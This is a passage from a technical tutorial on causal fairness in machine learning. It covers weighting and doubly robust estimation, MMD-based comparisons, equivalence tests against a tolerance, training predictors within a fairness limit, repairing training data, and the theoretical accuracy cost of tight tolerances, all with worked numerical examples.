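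Li and colleagues train a model of P(A = 1 | Z) for every possible parent set Z of A. If e is a person's estimated probability and f is their prediction, each person with A = 1 contributes f/e and each person with A = 0 contributes −f/(1 − e). Individual contributions are noisy (a prediction of 0.6 contributes 2 if A = 1 and e = 0.3), but their average estimates the difference between the two interventional means. Li and colleagues also fit another model to the contributions to estimate how the effect varies from person to person.

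*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* extends the weights to admissible attributes by using the joint probability of A = a and W = w. Anyone with a different value of W gets a weight of zero. With two sexes and ten equally popular departments, each estimate uses about a twentieth of the sample.

If nothing affects A, everyone in a group has the same weight and the method reduces to comparing the groups' predictions. Zuo and colleagues did this for their real test sets, which they split by sex or by age.

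Weighting fails when some people had almost no chance of having the value in question. Suppose only 1% of classes in rich neighbourhoods start low. The sample then has five such teachers, each with a weight of 100, and if the system fires two of them instead of one, the estimated rate rises by 10 percentage points. By the standard formula for effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares), these 405 teachers count as about 20 equally weighted ones. If the sample contained no such teacher, there would be nobody to reweight. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* therefore assumes that the probability of having the value is never zero.

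A common remedy is to clip the weights at a maximum, which reduces variance but adds bias. Clipping the weight of 100 to 10 and dividing by the total weight lowers the expected firing rate in the example from 13% to 3.2%, because teachers in rich neighbourhoods now have little weight. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* clipped weights at the 95th, 97.5th and 99th percentiles in simulations, and its results barely changed. This probably depends on having few extreme weights.

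The probabilities are also estimates. If the estimated chance of a low class in a rich neighbourhood is 25% instead of 20%, the weight falls from 5 to 4 and the estimated firing rate falls from 13% to 10.5%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate probabilities may cause mild violations of fairness.

### Using both models at once

Doubly robust estimation combines a model of the predictions with a model of the weights, and gives the right answer in large samples if either is correct. Let m(Z) be the modelled average prediction for people with A = a and adjustment variables Z. The estimate is the average over everybody of

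m(Z) + [1 if A = a, otherwise 0] × (Ŷ − m(Z)) / P(A = a | Z).

In the original teacher example, suppose m is right about poor neighbourhoods, at 1%, but gives 10% for rich ones, where the true rate is 25%. The average of m is then 5.5%. Among the 100 teachers with low classes in rich neighbourhoods, the actual rate is 15 points above the model's. With weights of 5, this difference adds 7.5 points to the average, bringing the total to 13%. If m is right and the weights are wrong, the errors Ŷ − m(Z) average zero in each neighbourhood, so the weighted errors do too, and the result is still 13%. If both are wrong, the result is not guaranteed to be 13%. With only five teachers of the relevant kind, the estimate would be unreliable whichever formula was used.

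*Doubly Robust Kernel Statistics for Testing Distributional Treatment Effects* (Fawkes, Hu and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea from means to whole distributions. It uses a permutation test, recomputing the statistic many times on shuffled data. *An Efficient Doubly-Robust Test for the Kernel Treatment Effect* (2023) avoids this recomputation, but still requires that everyone could have had either value of A and that the data include all common causes. Both papers test whether any effect exists, not whether the effect is below ε.

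### The maximum mean discrepancy

Either route yields two sets of predictions, one for each intervention. For yes/no predictions, the modeller subtracts one positive rate from the other. For scores, Zuo and colleagues and *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* both use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a kernel k(x, y) that measures how similar two predictions are. Zuo and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/σ), which equals 1 for identical predictions and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ.

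The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first distribution, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. For predictions x₁, …, xₙ under one intervention and y₁, …, yₘ under the other, the sample version is

MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

If the two distributions are the same, predictions from different interventions are as similar on average as predictions from the same one, and the true MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, any difference between the distributions makes the MMD positive. A linear kernel, k(x, y) = xy, lacks this property because it reduces the MMD to the difference between the two means, the measure Zuo and colleagues used for the loan data.

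The sample formula is biased upwards because it compares each prediction with itself, which overstates the similarity within each sample. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an unbiased version, which leaves out these self-comparisons and divides by n(n − 1) and m(m − 1) instead of n² and m². This version averages zero for identical distributions, so it can be negative. The original formula's bias is large in small samples. With 19 and 20 yes/no predictions and a true "yes" rate of 50% in both groups, the biased MMD² averages 0.032, as though the two rates differed by 16 percentage points.

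### Converting an MMD into a tolerance

For yes/no predictions the MMD is proportional to the gap. If the positive rates are p and q, the formula simplifies to

MMD = |p − q| × √(2 − 2k(0, 1)).

With σ = 1, k(0, 1) = 1/e and the constant is about 1.12, so a tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to an MMD of 0.056. With σ = 10, the constant is 0.44 and the same tolerance corresponds to an MMD of 0.022. Readers therefore need to know the kernel and bandwidth to interpret an MMD.

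The gap implied by a reported MMD also depends on whether the value is squared. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* uses "MMD" for the squared distance in its derivations. For a yes/no prediction with σ = 1, a value of 0.069 would mean a gap of 0.06 if it is an MMD and 0.23 if it is an MMD².

For continuous predictions with a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is at most √2 times the total variation distance, so a total variation of 0.05 keeps the MMD below 0.071. But a small MMD does not limit the total variation. Suppose scores are spread evenly over 0.000, 0.002, ..., 0.998 under do(A = 0), and over 0.001, 0.003, ..., 0.999 under do(A = 1). No score occurs under both interventions, so the total variation is 1. Yet every score is only 0.001 away from a score under the other intervention, and with σ = 1 the MMD is below 0.0015.

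To exploit that difference, an employer would have to select people by whether the third decimal of their prediction is odd, and no single cut-off produces a gap above 0.002. The earlier predictor that gives everybody 0.49 under one intervention and 0.51 under the other is more worrying. With a cut-off of 0.50, its gap in hiring rates is 1, but its MMD is only 0.028, half the value that corresponds to ε = 0.05 for yes/no predictions. A narrower bandwidth would give a larger MMD for this shift.

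### Comparing many groups quickly

With many values of A, computing an MMD for every pair becomes slow. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* instead averages all the interventional distributions into one, called the barycentre, and compares each distribution with it. For N values of A, the sum of squared MMDs over all ordered pairs is exactly 2N times the sum of squared MMDs from the barycentre.

We can check this with the lender from the second section, whose approval rates are 50%, 45% and 55%. The kernel's constant multiplies both sides equally, so we only need to compare squared gaps. Over ordered pairs, they sum to 2 × (0.05² + 0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.03. The barycentre has a rate of 50%, so the other side is 2 × 3 × (0² + 0.05² + 0.05²), which is also 0.03. With ten age bands, comparing each band with the barycentre takes ten comparisons instead of 45. But we can't determine the largest gap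 from the total, so checking Definition 3.1 still requires comparing the individual pairs.

The kernel also takes a lot of computation, because the sample formula compares every prediction with every other one. Random Fourier features reduce this work by approximating the kernel. The modeller draws random frequencies ω and offsets b, and converts each prediction y into a list of values cos(ωy + b). After scaling, the dot product of two people's lists approximates the kernel between their predictions. The modeller then only has to average the lists within each group, applying the inverse probability weights, and measure the distance between the averages. With 5,000 people and the 128 features that *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* uses, this requires 640,000 cosines instead of 25 million kernel values.

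### Why a non-significant difference is not evidence of fairness

An ordinary significance test assumes that the gap is zero and rejects that assumption if the data would be surprising under it. Failing to reject may only mean that the sample is too small, as Liu and Gandy (2026) emphasise in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*.

Zuo and colleagues' student test set is a good illustration, with 19 cases for one sex and 20 for the other. They predicted grades, but suppose the school had wanted yes/no predictions, with about half of them positive. The standard error of the gap would be

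√(0.25/19 + 0.25/20) ≈ 0.16.

A test at the usual 5% level would then miss a true gap of 0.20 about three-quarters of the time, even though that gap is four times a tolerance of 0.05. Zuo and colleagues warn that unfairness measured on so few cases may not be accurate, and they also report it on the larger simulated training set.

Large samples cause the opposite problem. With two million people in each group, an estimated gap of 0.001 is statistically significant, even though it is far below a tolerance of ε = 0.05. Most existing fairness tests still use the hypothesis of exact equality, along with a fixed dataset, as *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) observes.

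### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that the gap is at least ε. The auditor may claim fairness only if the data reject that hypothesis. The technique comes from drug research, where a manufacturer has to show that a generic drug works as well as the original.

The simplest version uses two one-sided tests. Let d be the signed difference between the rates. One test must reject d ≥ ε and the other must reject d ≤ −ε. If each test uses a 5% level, the auditor can equivalently check that the interval given by the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors lies entirely between −ε and ε.

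Suppose the estimated gap is 0.02 and the tolerance is 0.05. The margin of 0.03 must be at least 1.645 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most 0.018. With rates near 50%, that requires about 1,500 people per group. The required sample size rises steeply as the estimate approaches the tolerance.

| Estimated gap | People needed per group to support ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 540 |
| 0.01 | 850 |
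| 0.02 | 1,500 |
| 0.03 | 3,400 |
| 0.04 | 13,500 |

These numbers apply once the estimate is known. An auditor planning a study needs a larger sample, because a true gap of 0.02 will produce an estimate above 0.02 about half the time. For an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below epsilon, the auditor needs about 3,400 people per group. Rates far from 50% require fewer people. When rates are near 10%, an observed estimate of 0.02 needs only about 540 per group. If the estimate uses weights, these figures refer to the effective sample size.

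By this standard, groups of 19 and 20 students were too small to support ε = 0.05. Even an estimated gap of zero would have supported only a tolerance of about 0.26. The loan test set was larger, with roughly 340 borrowers aged 23 and 110 aged 30 if the random split kept their proportions. For yes/no predictions near 50%, an estimated gap of zero in that set would support a tolerance of about 0.09.

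The auditor has to repeat the test for every pair of values of A, every setting of the admissible attributes and every possible adjustment set. Each test can still use a 5% significance level. The auditor claims fairness only if every test passes, so a false claim requires a comparison that violates the tolerance to pass its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

For continuous scores, Liu and Gandy build equivalence tests on the MMD. One test uses a normal approximation for the estimated MMD², which can lead to too many false findings of equivalence when the tolerance is small. The yes/no case illustrates the problem because MMD² is then proportional to the squared difference in rates, and the square of a quantity that varies around zero is far from normally distributed. Their alternative test uses resampling, which controls this error better but needs more data to detect equivalence.

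They also propose choosing the tolerance from the data, as the smallest one the test could confirm with a given probability. This is useful for learning what a sample can establish, but it is a poor way to set a fairness standard because an auditor who collected less data would get a looser tolerance.

### Proving a violation

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, test against a tolerance in the other direction. Their null hypothesis is that the disparity lies between zero and the tolerance. Rejecting it certifies a violation, but failing to reject it does not certify compliance. This suits a regulator who must not accuse a firm wrongly. The chance of a false accusation is 5% when the disparity equals the tolerance, and when the disparity is smaller, that chance shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

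With 1,500 people per group, rates near 50% and a tolerance of 0.05, an auditor who has fixed the direction of the disparity in advance can draw one of three conclusions:

- An estimate of 0.02 or less supports the claim that the gap is within the tolerance (unless it is below −0.02, which raises the same doubt in the other direction).
- An estimate of 0.08 or more supports the claim that it exceeds the tolerance.
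- Anything in between supports neither claim.

Tang and colleagues recognise that avoiding false accusations means missing some real violations. They offer more sensitive tests for early screening, which have a higher rate of false alarms near the tolerance. Such a screening result is a reason to collect more data.

These error rates don't account for a wrong causal graph, a missing common cause or a badly fitted density. A larger sample narrows the interval around the estimate even if the estimate is of the wrong quantity.

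### When the auditor can edit the input

Some predictors, such as language models that screen job applications, take the sensitive attribute or a signal of it as part of an input that anyone can edit. An auditor can change the name on a résumé, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did in their 2004 experiment, and compare the model's two decisions. This requires no causal graph or weighting, because the auditor assigns the name.

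Testing each résumé under both names also requires less data. Suppose changing the name alters 10% of decisions, 6% in one direction and 4% in the other. The gap is again 0.02, but about 300 résumés are enough to support ε = 0.05, compared with 1,500 per group for separate samples. The auditor also sees how many individual decisions change, which observational data can't show. If the model's answers vary at random, submitting some résumés twice under the same name shows how many changes are due to chance.

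An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had five models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned social identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and scored black men lower. At a given hiring threshold, the probability of being hired differed by about 1 to 3 percentage points, which would be within a tolerance of 0.05.

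Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps when they made the task more realistic by adding details such as company names, descriptions of company culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring black over white candidates and women over men. Simple instructions to avoid bias, which earlier studies had found effective, no longer removed the difference. Developers have since replaced the models in both audits, but the contrast suggests that a passing result holds only for prompts like the ones tested.

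Both audits measure a direct effect of the edited input, averaged over résumés. Because the auditor holds a person's education, experience and test scores fixed, the audits do not measure the total effect of sex or race, which also includes any influence on those qualifications. They may also miss part of the model's response to perceived sex if a résumé with a man's name still lists a women's sports team.

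## Training a predictor to stay within the tolerance

An audit can show that a predictor exceeds the tolerance. To get a predictor that stays within the tolerance, the modeller has to change the training objective or the training data.

### The epsilon-IFair objective

Zuo and colleagues call their training method epsilon-IFair. The predictor is a neural network that takes every recorded attribute as an input, including A and its descendants. Training chooses the network's parameters to minimise

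(1/n) Σ ℓ(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) + λ × (estimated interventional gap).

The first term is the average prediction loss, such as squared error, over n real records. The second is the estimated gap multiplied by a penalty weight, λ. Each training step runs the current network on the real records to compute the loss and on the simulated people described in the previous section to compute the gap. It then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the sum of the two terms.

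Zuo and colleagues describe this as constrained optimisation, but the objective contains no constraint and no epsilon. The tolerance ε is a limit on the gap, while λ is an exchange rate between loss and gap. The small model shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Take predictors of the form 0.2X + gA + constant, with a mean gap of s = 0.2 + g. If the constant is chosen well, the squared error exceeds its minimum by (0.2 − s)²/4, so training minimises

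(0.2 − s)²/4 + λ|s|.

The solution is s = 0.2 − 2λ for λ up to 0.1, and s = 0 for larger λ. Setting λ to 0.05 gives a gap of 0.10, and a gap of 0.05 requires λ = 0.075.

The right λ also depends on the units. If the employer multiplies every performance figure by 100, the squared error grows by a factor of 10,000 and the gap by a factor of 100, so getting the same predictor now requires λ = 7.5. Zuo and colleagues tried values from 0 to 100 in their main simulations, from 0 to 250 on the student records and from 2 to 150 on the loan records. The user can't tell from any of these values what gap to expect, and so has to measure it after training.

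### What the penalty can miss

Penalising the gap at one setting of the admissible attributes, or its average over settings, does not keep the gap small at every setting. Zuo and colleagues fix each admissible attribute at its mean in their simulations. Suppose the test score X is admissible in the small model, where its mean is 0.5, and consider the predictor 0.2X + 0.1(X − 0.5)A. At a score of 0.5, A makes no difference, so the penalty is zero. At a score of 1.5, A raises the prediction by 0.1, which is twice a tolerance of 0.05. Penalising the largest gap over a grid of scores would give better protection.

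A weighted sum can also miss a good model altogether. Suppose training could produce three classifiers:

| Classifier | Error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 10% | 0.20 |
| Intermediate | 18% | 0.05 |
| Strict | 20% | 0 |

At ε = 0.05, the intermediate classifier is the most accurate classifier allowed. But its weighted sum, 0.18 + 0.05λ, is lower than the strict classifier's only if λ is below 0.4, and lower than the unconstrained classifier's only if λ is above 0.53. No λ meets both conditions, so minimizing the sum never selects it, and a user who tries every λ ends up with the strict classifier and an error rate of 20%.

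This cannot happen if the loss and the gap are both convex functions of the parameters, as they are for a linear predictor with squared error and a mean gap. The most accurate predictor within any tolerance then also minimises the weighted sum for some λ, but this is not guaranteed for neural networks.

If lotteries are acceptable, the user can do better than the intermediate classifier. Applying the unconstrained classifier to a random quarter of applicants and the strict one to the rest gives a gap of 0.05 and an error rate of 17.5%. However, two identical applicants may then get different decisions by chance.

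### From a set of models to one that passes

Because λ does not determine the gap, a user with a fixed tolerance needs a selection procedure:

1. Train a model for each of several values of λ, from zero up to a value that nearly eliminates the gap.
2. Estimate each model's gap on separate records and compute an upper confidence limit, taking the worst case over all the comparisons that the definition requires.
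3. Among the models whose upper limit is below ε, keep the most accurate.
4. Test that model again on fresh records.

The second step must use real records that were not used to fit the densities. Otherwise the estimate repeats the densities' errors. In the earlier example with 200 people in each group, the estimated effect of A on the test score has a standard error of 0.1. A predictor that exactly cancels the estimated effect would typically leave a true gap of about 0.02, even though the gap among the simulated people would be zero.

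The fourth step is necessary because choosing among several models favours those whose gaps were underestimated by chance. Zuo and colleagues used seven values of λ on the student records. If seven models all had a true gap of exactly ε and their estimates were independent, at least one would pass a 5% test with probability 30%. Estimates from the same records are correlated, which lowers this probability, but it can still be well above 5%.

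A user who is short of data can skip the fourth step by fixing the order of the tests in advance, from the largest λ to the smallest, and stopping at the first failure. The user then keeps the last model that passed. That model can violate the tolerance only if the first violating model in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The test applies to one trained network. Zuo and colleagues trained each model 20 times on the student records and 10 times on the loan records, from different random starting points, and reported averages. Averages are a sensible way to compare methods, but a small average gap does not show that the network an employer installs has a small gap. If no model passes, the user can instead choose a predictor that uses only admissible attributes and non-descendants of A. If the causal graph is right, that predictor does not need the test.

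### A threshold for each person

Li and colleagues put a threshold, C, into the objective itself. Write τᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾ for the estimated effect of A on person i's prediction if m is the true parent set. Training minimises

(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ × maxₘ (1/N) Σ max(0, |τᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾| − C).

An effect between −C and C adds no penalty, and an effect outside that range adds a penalty of λ/N times the excess. Li and colleagues chose a penalty because they think requiring an effect of exactly zero for every individual is unrealistic and would reduce accuracy too much.

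Since the effects depend on the predictor, training alternates between two updates after fitting the weights once for each parent set:

- With the predictor held fixed, update the model that estimates the effects under each parent set.
- With those models held fixed, update the predictor to reduce the objective.

In the second update, the program has to account for how the estimated effects change with the predictor. If it treats them as constants, changing the predictor leaves the penalty unchanged, and the update reduces only the prediction error.

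In the small model, every person's effect equals the mean gap s, so the two objectives are easy to compare.

| λ | Gap with epsilon-IFair's penalty | Gap with a threshold of C = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 or more | 0 | 0.05 |

With a threshold, any sufficiently large λ gives the same result, so the user doesn't have to find the one value that matches the tolerance.

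C and ε are not interchangeable when effects differ between people. Suppose A raises the prediction by 0.30 for a tenth of the population and by 0.02 for everyone else. The mean gap is 0.048, which is within a tolerance of 0.05, but the average excess over C = 0.05 is 0.025, so the objective still penalises the predictor. This penalty helps a user who worries about large effects on a minority, but it may reduce accuracy unnecessarily for a user who only needs to limit the population gap. The mean gap can also exceed C by up to the average excess, as explained earlier, so a predictor trained with C may not meet a tolerance of ε = C.

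The individual estimates can also be unreliable. Li and colleagues estimate them with a regression on a person's recorded attributes, which can include descendants of A. In the small model, the true effect of A on the predictor 0.2X is 0.2 for everyone. A flexible regression on the test score would estimate it as 0 for people who score 0.5 and as about 0.51 for people who score 2, because a high score is evidence that A = 1. These errors average out over the population, so the bound on the mean gap still holds, but the threshold no longer reliably limits the effect for any individual. Using only non-descendants of A in the regression would avoid this problem.

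### The worst adjustment set and a smooth maximum

*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* also penalises the worst case, but it compares whole distributions. Its objective is the loss plus λ times the largest total squared MMD over the possible adjustment sets, with no threshold. Squaring makes the penalty very flat near zero. In the small model, a penalty of λs² gives a gap of 0.2/(1 + 4λ), which reaches 0.05 at λ = 0.75 but never reaches 0.

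Taking a maximum creates a difficulty for training, which relies on gradients. The gradient of a maximum jumps whenever a different adjustment set becomes the worst. The method therefore replaces the maximum with a smooth function called Mellowmax. For penalties g₁, …, g_M it is

(1/ω) log[(1/M) Σ exp(ωgₘ)],

where ω controls the sharpness. The result always lies between the average and the maximum, and approaches the maximum as ω grows.

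The disability example shows why ω matters. The three possible gaps were 0.12, 0.03 and 0, with an average of 0.05. With ω = 100, Mellowmax gives 0.109, close to the maximum of 0.12. With ω = 1, it gives 0.051, which is almost the average and would hide the violation. Smoothing improved performance in the experiments in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, but the final audit should still use the ordinary maximum because the smooth version can understate the worst case.

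### Confining an effect to an interval

An older approach treats the tolerance as a hard constraint. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, proposed fitting a model by maximum likelihood while keeping an estimated causal effect between a lower and an upper limit. The fitted model describes a hypothetical "fair world", the distribution closest to the real one among those that satisfy the limits. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The limits need not be symmetric, so the user can tolerate a larger effect in one direction than in the other.

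This effect is path-specific, meaning it follows only the causal paths the user considers unfair. For example, it could measure how hiring would change if an applicant's sex changed but their qualifications stayed as they would have been under the original sex. The interventional condition instead sets admissible attributes to the same value w for everyone. Path-specific effects require stronger assumptions because they combine outcomes from two different interventions. Nabi and Shpitser also refuse to correct for an effect that the data cannot identify without further assumptions, whereas Zuo and colleagues average over the possible causal graphs.

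New applicants are a problem because they come from the real world, not the fair one. Nabi and Shpitser handled this by averaging over the attributes whose distribution differs between the two worlds, which discards their information about each applicant. In *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) measured how much this worsens predictions on simulated datasets of 5,000 records, with the direct effect limited to between −0.05 and 0.05.

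| Method | Direct effect in the fitted distribution | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.19 | 1.00 |
| Original constrained method | 0.05 | 3.50 |
| Effect rewritten as a single coefficient | 0.00 | 3.38 |
| Reweighted records | 0.02 | 1.17 |

The third method rewrites the regression so that the unfair effect is a single coefficient. The constraint then limits only that coefficient, and standard software can fit the model. The method barely improves accuracy because it still averages over attributes.

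The fourth method trains on past and new applicants together, keeps all their attributes, and weights the records so that the average effect is close to zero. Its error is close to the unconstrained model's. But its effect of 0.02 is measured in the reweighted population. If the effect varies between applicants, reweighting can lower the average without making the predictor fairer to the people who apply. Anyone who needs to meet Definition 3.1 would have to measure the effect again with the real population's weights.

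These results are now mainly of historical interest. Later work, such as *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), applies limits on path-specific effects to the general problem of minimising prediction error.

### Repairing the training data

Salimi and colleagues change the training data instead of the training algorithm. They insert and delete records until, among people with the same admissible attributes, the outcome is independent of the inadmissible ones. Suppose a construction company's records show that it hired 60 of 100 strong men and 30 of 100 strong women. Strength is admissible, so the repaired data must show the same hiring rate for both groups. Anyone can then train a model on the repaired data without knowing about causal fairness, which is useful when the owner of the data does not control the later models.

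*CausalPre* argues that such repairs can distort other relationships, for example by making it appear that all women are weak and all men strong. Its method aims to preserve the joint distribution of everything except the outcome, then makes the outcome depend only on admissible attributes and on attributes unrelated to the sensitive one. In the example, the method changes 15 hired men to rejected and 15 rejected women to hired, so both groups have a hiring rate of 45%.

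Estimating the joint distribution directly is impractical, because 20 attributes with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations. *CausalPre* therefore groups strongly related attributes into small, overlapping sets and combines the sets' distributions. It does not need a causal graph, but the user has to sort the attributes into categories. If the user wrongly lists a descendant of A as unrelated to it, the repaired data will preserve an unfair route.

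Both repairs are designed to achieve justifiable fairness, which is stricter than Zuo and colleagues' condition. The 2026 paper *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* pursues the same goal for data with incomplete attributes. A repair can only hold recorded attributes fixed, so if the company never measured strength, the repair cannot separate the legitimate influence of strength from discrimination.

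The guarantee covers only what *CausalPre* and Salimi and colleagues call a reasonable classifier, one whose predicted probabilities closely match those in the repaired data for every combination of inputs. Ordinary modelling choices can break this condition even when the repair is perfect. Suppose 80% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants are strong, and the repaired data shows hiring rates of 45% for strong applicants and 5% for others. If an engineer drops strength to simplify the model but keeps hobbies that reveal gender, the model will predict 37% for men and 13% for women. Fixing everyone's strength by intervention leaves this gap of 0.24 unchanged.

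Predicted probabilities that closely match the repaired rate may still lead to different decisions for men and women. If every predicted probability is within 0.02 of the repaired rate, strong men might score 0.46 and strong women 0.44, and a cut-off of 0.45 would separate them completely, as in the earlier example with scores of 0.49 and 0.51.

A full repair of this kind has no adjustable tolerance. *CausalPre* includes a variant that balances fairness against usefulness, and in principle a user could also stop a repair early. In the example, changing 12 or 13 records in each group instead of 15 would leave hiring rates of about 47.5% and 42.5%, a difference of 0.05. But this is the gap in the data, and a classifier trained on that data may have a larger or smaller one, so a user who needs a particular ε has to test the finished classifier.

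## How accuracy depends on the tolerance in theory

Even with unlimited data, the right causal graph and the best training method, a predictor that meets a tight tolerance predicts the recorded outcomes less accurately than the best unconstrained predictor. If the modeller measures accuracy by squared error and limits the mean gap, a short formula gives the size of this loss of accuracy.

### The cost of a limit on the mean gap

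Let m be the best unconstrained prediction, which is the average outcome among people with the same recorded attributes, including A. The squared error of any other predictor Ŷ is larger by the average of (Ŷ − m)².

Suppose nothing causes A, no attribute is admissible, a share p of the population has A = 1, and m has a mean gap of D in favour of that group. To reduce the gap to ε, a predictor has to lower the average prediction for A = 1 by some amount u and raise the average for A = 0 by some amount v, where u + v = D − ε. The cheapest way to move a group's average is to move everyone in the group equally, because squaring makes a few large changes cost more than many small ones. The increase in error is then pu² + (1 − p)v². This is smallest when u = (1 − p)(D − ε) and v = p(D − ε), which gives

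increase in squared error = p(1 − p)(D − ε)² if ε is below D, and 0 otherwise.

In the small model, p is 0.5 and D is 0.2, so exact fairness adds 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01 to the error. Ignoring X and predicting the average for everyone adds 0.05. A tolerance of 0.1 adds 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025, so allowing half the original gap avoids three quarters of the error that exact fairness adds. The first reductions in the gap add almost no error, but each further reduction of the same size adds more. Reducing the gap from 0.01 to 0 adds 39 times as much error as reducing it from 0.20 to 0.19.

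The loss of accuracy also depends on the sizes of the groups. If only 5% of people have A = 1, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, and exact fairness raises the average squared error by 0.0019 instead of 0.01. But a small average increase across the population can hide a large loss of accuracy for a minority. Here the smaller group's predictions move by 0.19 and the larger group's by only 0.01, so the squared error rises by 0.0361 in the smaller group and by 0.0001 in the larger one.

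With more than two groups, the best predictor changes the average predictions only for the groups at the extremes. Suppose three equally large groups have average predictions of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. With a tolerance of 0.05, the outer two averages move to 0.475 and 0.525, and the middle one stays at 0.50.

### Predictors that may not use A

The formula assumes that the predictor is allowed to use A. In the small model, the most accurate predictor that meets a tolerance of ε on the mean is 0.2X − (0.2 − ε)(A − 0.5), which gives applicants with the same test score different predictions depending on A. An employer who is not allowed to do this, or objects to it, can only change how the predictor uses X.

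A predictor of the form cX plus a constant has a gap of |c|, so c has to fall from 0.2 to ε. Since X has a variance of 1.25, this raises the mean squared error by 1.25(0.2 − ε)².

| Tolerance | Cost if the predictor may use A | Cost for cX plus a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.0006 | 0.0031 |
| 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| 0.05 | 0.0056 | 0.0281 |
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 |

At every tolerance, the restricted predictor loses five times as much accuracy as the one that uses A, and at zero it loses as much as discarding X would. An employer who can't use A, and who accepts the accuracy loss that exact fairness requires with A, can reduce the gap only to about 0.11. The restricted predictor loses more because lowering c also removes information about differences between applicants in the same group.

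The factor of five is 1 divided by 0.2, the squared correlation between A and X. If X were almost a perfect proxy for A, banning the use of A would reduce accuracy only slightly further, because the predictor could make nearly the same correction through X. In the small model, replacing cX with a curved function of X lowers the accuracy loss under exact fairness only from 0.050 to 0.049, and the best such function gives some applicants a lower prediction for a higher score.

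### When something causes A

If other variables affect A, the cheapest correction is no longer the same for everyone in a group. Let Z be an adjustment set and e(Z) the probability that A = 1 given Z. The inverse probability weights from the section on estimation express the mean gap as the average of hŶ, where h is 1/e(Z) for people with A = 1 and −1/(1 − e(Z)) for people with A = 0. The size of h shows how strongly a change in one person's prediction affects the gap, and mathematicians call h the gradient of the constraint. The cheapest correction changes each prediction in proportion to h:

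Ŷ = m − (D − ε)h / E[h²].

The increase in squared error is (D − ε)² / E[h²], where E[h²] = E[1/(e(Z)(1 − e(Z)))]. This increase is again p(1 − p)(D − ε)² if e(Z) is the same for everyone, and it is smaller for the same D if e(Z) varies.

*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* proves a more general version of this result for effects along chosen causal paths. It focuses on effects of exactly zero and notes that the method extends to upper limits on the effects. For squared error, the extension replaces D with D − ε.

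In the paper's main example, a background variable is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and the probability that A = 1 rises with it from 12% to 88%. Having A = 1 rather than A = 0 raises the best prediction by 0.75 for everyone. Giving everyone the prediction for A = 0 removes this difference but adds 0.28 to the squared error, partly because it lowers the average prediction. Adding a constant to restore the average reduces the increase in error to 0.14. The best correction adds only 0.10, because it makes the largest changes for people whose value of A is unusual given their background.

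Accuracy falls less in these cases, but a few people's predictions change a lot. Suppose 1% of one half of the population has A = 1, and 50% of the other half does. E[h²] is then about 52, and exact fairness raises the mean squared error by only 0.019D², compared with 0.25D² for two equal groups without confounding. But the predictions for the rare 1% move by almost twice the original gap. *Fair Risk Minimization* calls the smaller loss of accuracy a "blessing of positivity violations" and warns that some groups will bear most of the correction. These groups also have the least data, so the correction depends on a few records.

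If the user limits only the direct effect of A, the gradient also depends on the mediators, the variables that carry the rest of A's influence. For people with A = 1, h is multiplied by a ratio that compares how common their mediator values would be under A = 0 and under A = 1. In the paper's example, A makes a yes/no mediator more likely to be "yes". The changes are largest for people with A = 1 whose mediator is "no" despite a background that makes "yes" likely. Their ratio can reach about 4.5.

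The modeller must remove the fitted predictor's gap, which may differ from the effect of A on the outcome. If a badly fitted model in the small example returns 0.1X, its gap is 0.1, so subtracting the full 0.2A would leave a gap of 0.1 in the other direction. In the paper's simulations with a wrong outcome model, two estimators based on the fitted predictions still brought the effect to zero in large samples, but an estimator that weighted the recorded outcomes did not.

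### Yes/no outcomes

The squared-error solution can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. Suppose the firing rates in the teacher example are the best predictions of a yes/no outcome. The interventional gap is 0.086, and the fair predictions below reduce it to zero in two ways.

| Teachers | Share | Best prediction | Fair, squared error | Fair, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low class, rich neighbourhood | 10% | 25% | 18.1% | 14.9% |
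| Low class, poor neighbourhood | 40% | 1% | −0.7% | 0.8% |
| High class, rich neighbourhood | 40% | 6.75% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| High class, poor neighbourhood | 10% | 2% | 8.9% | 7.5% |

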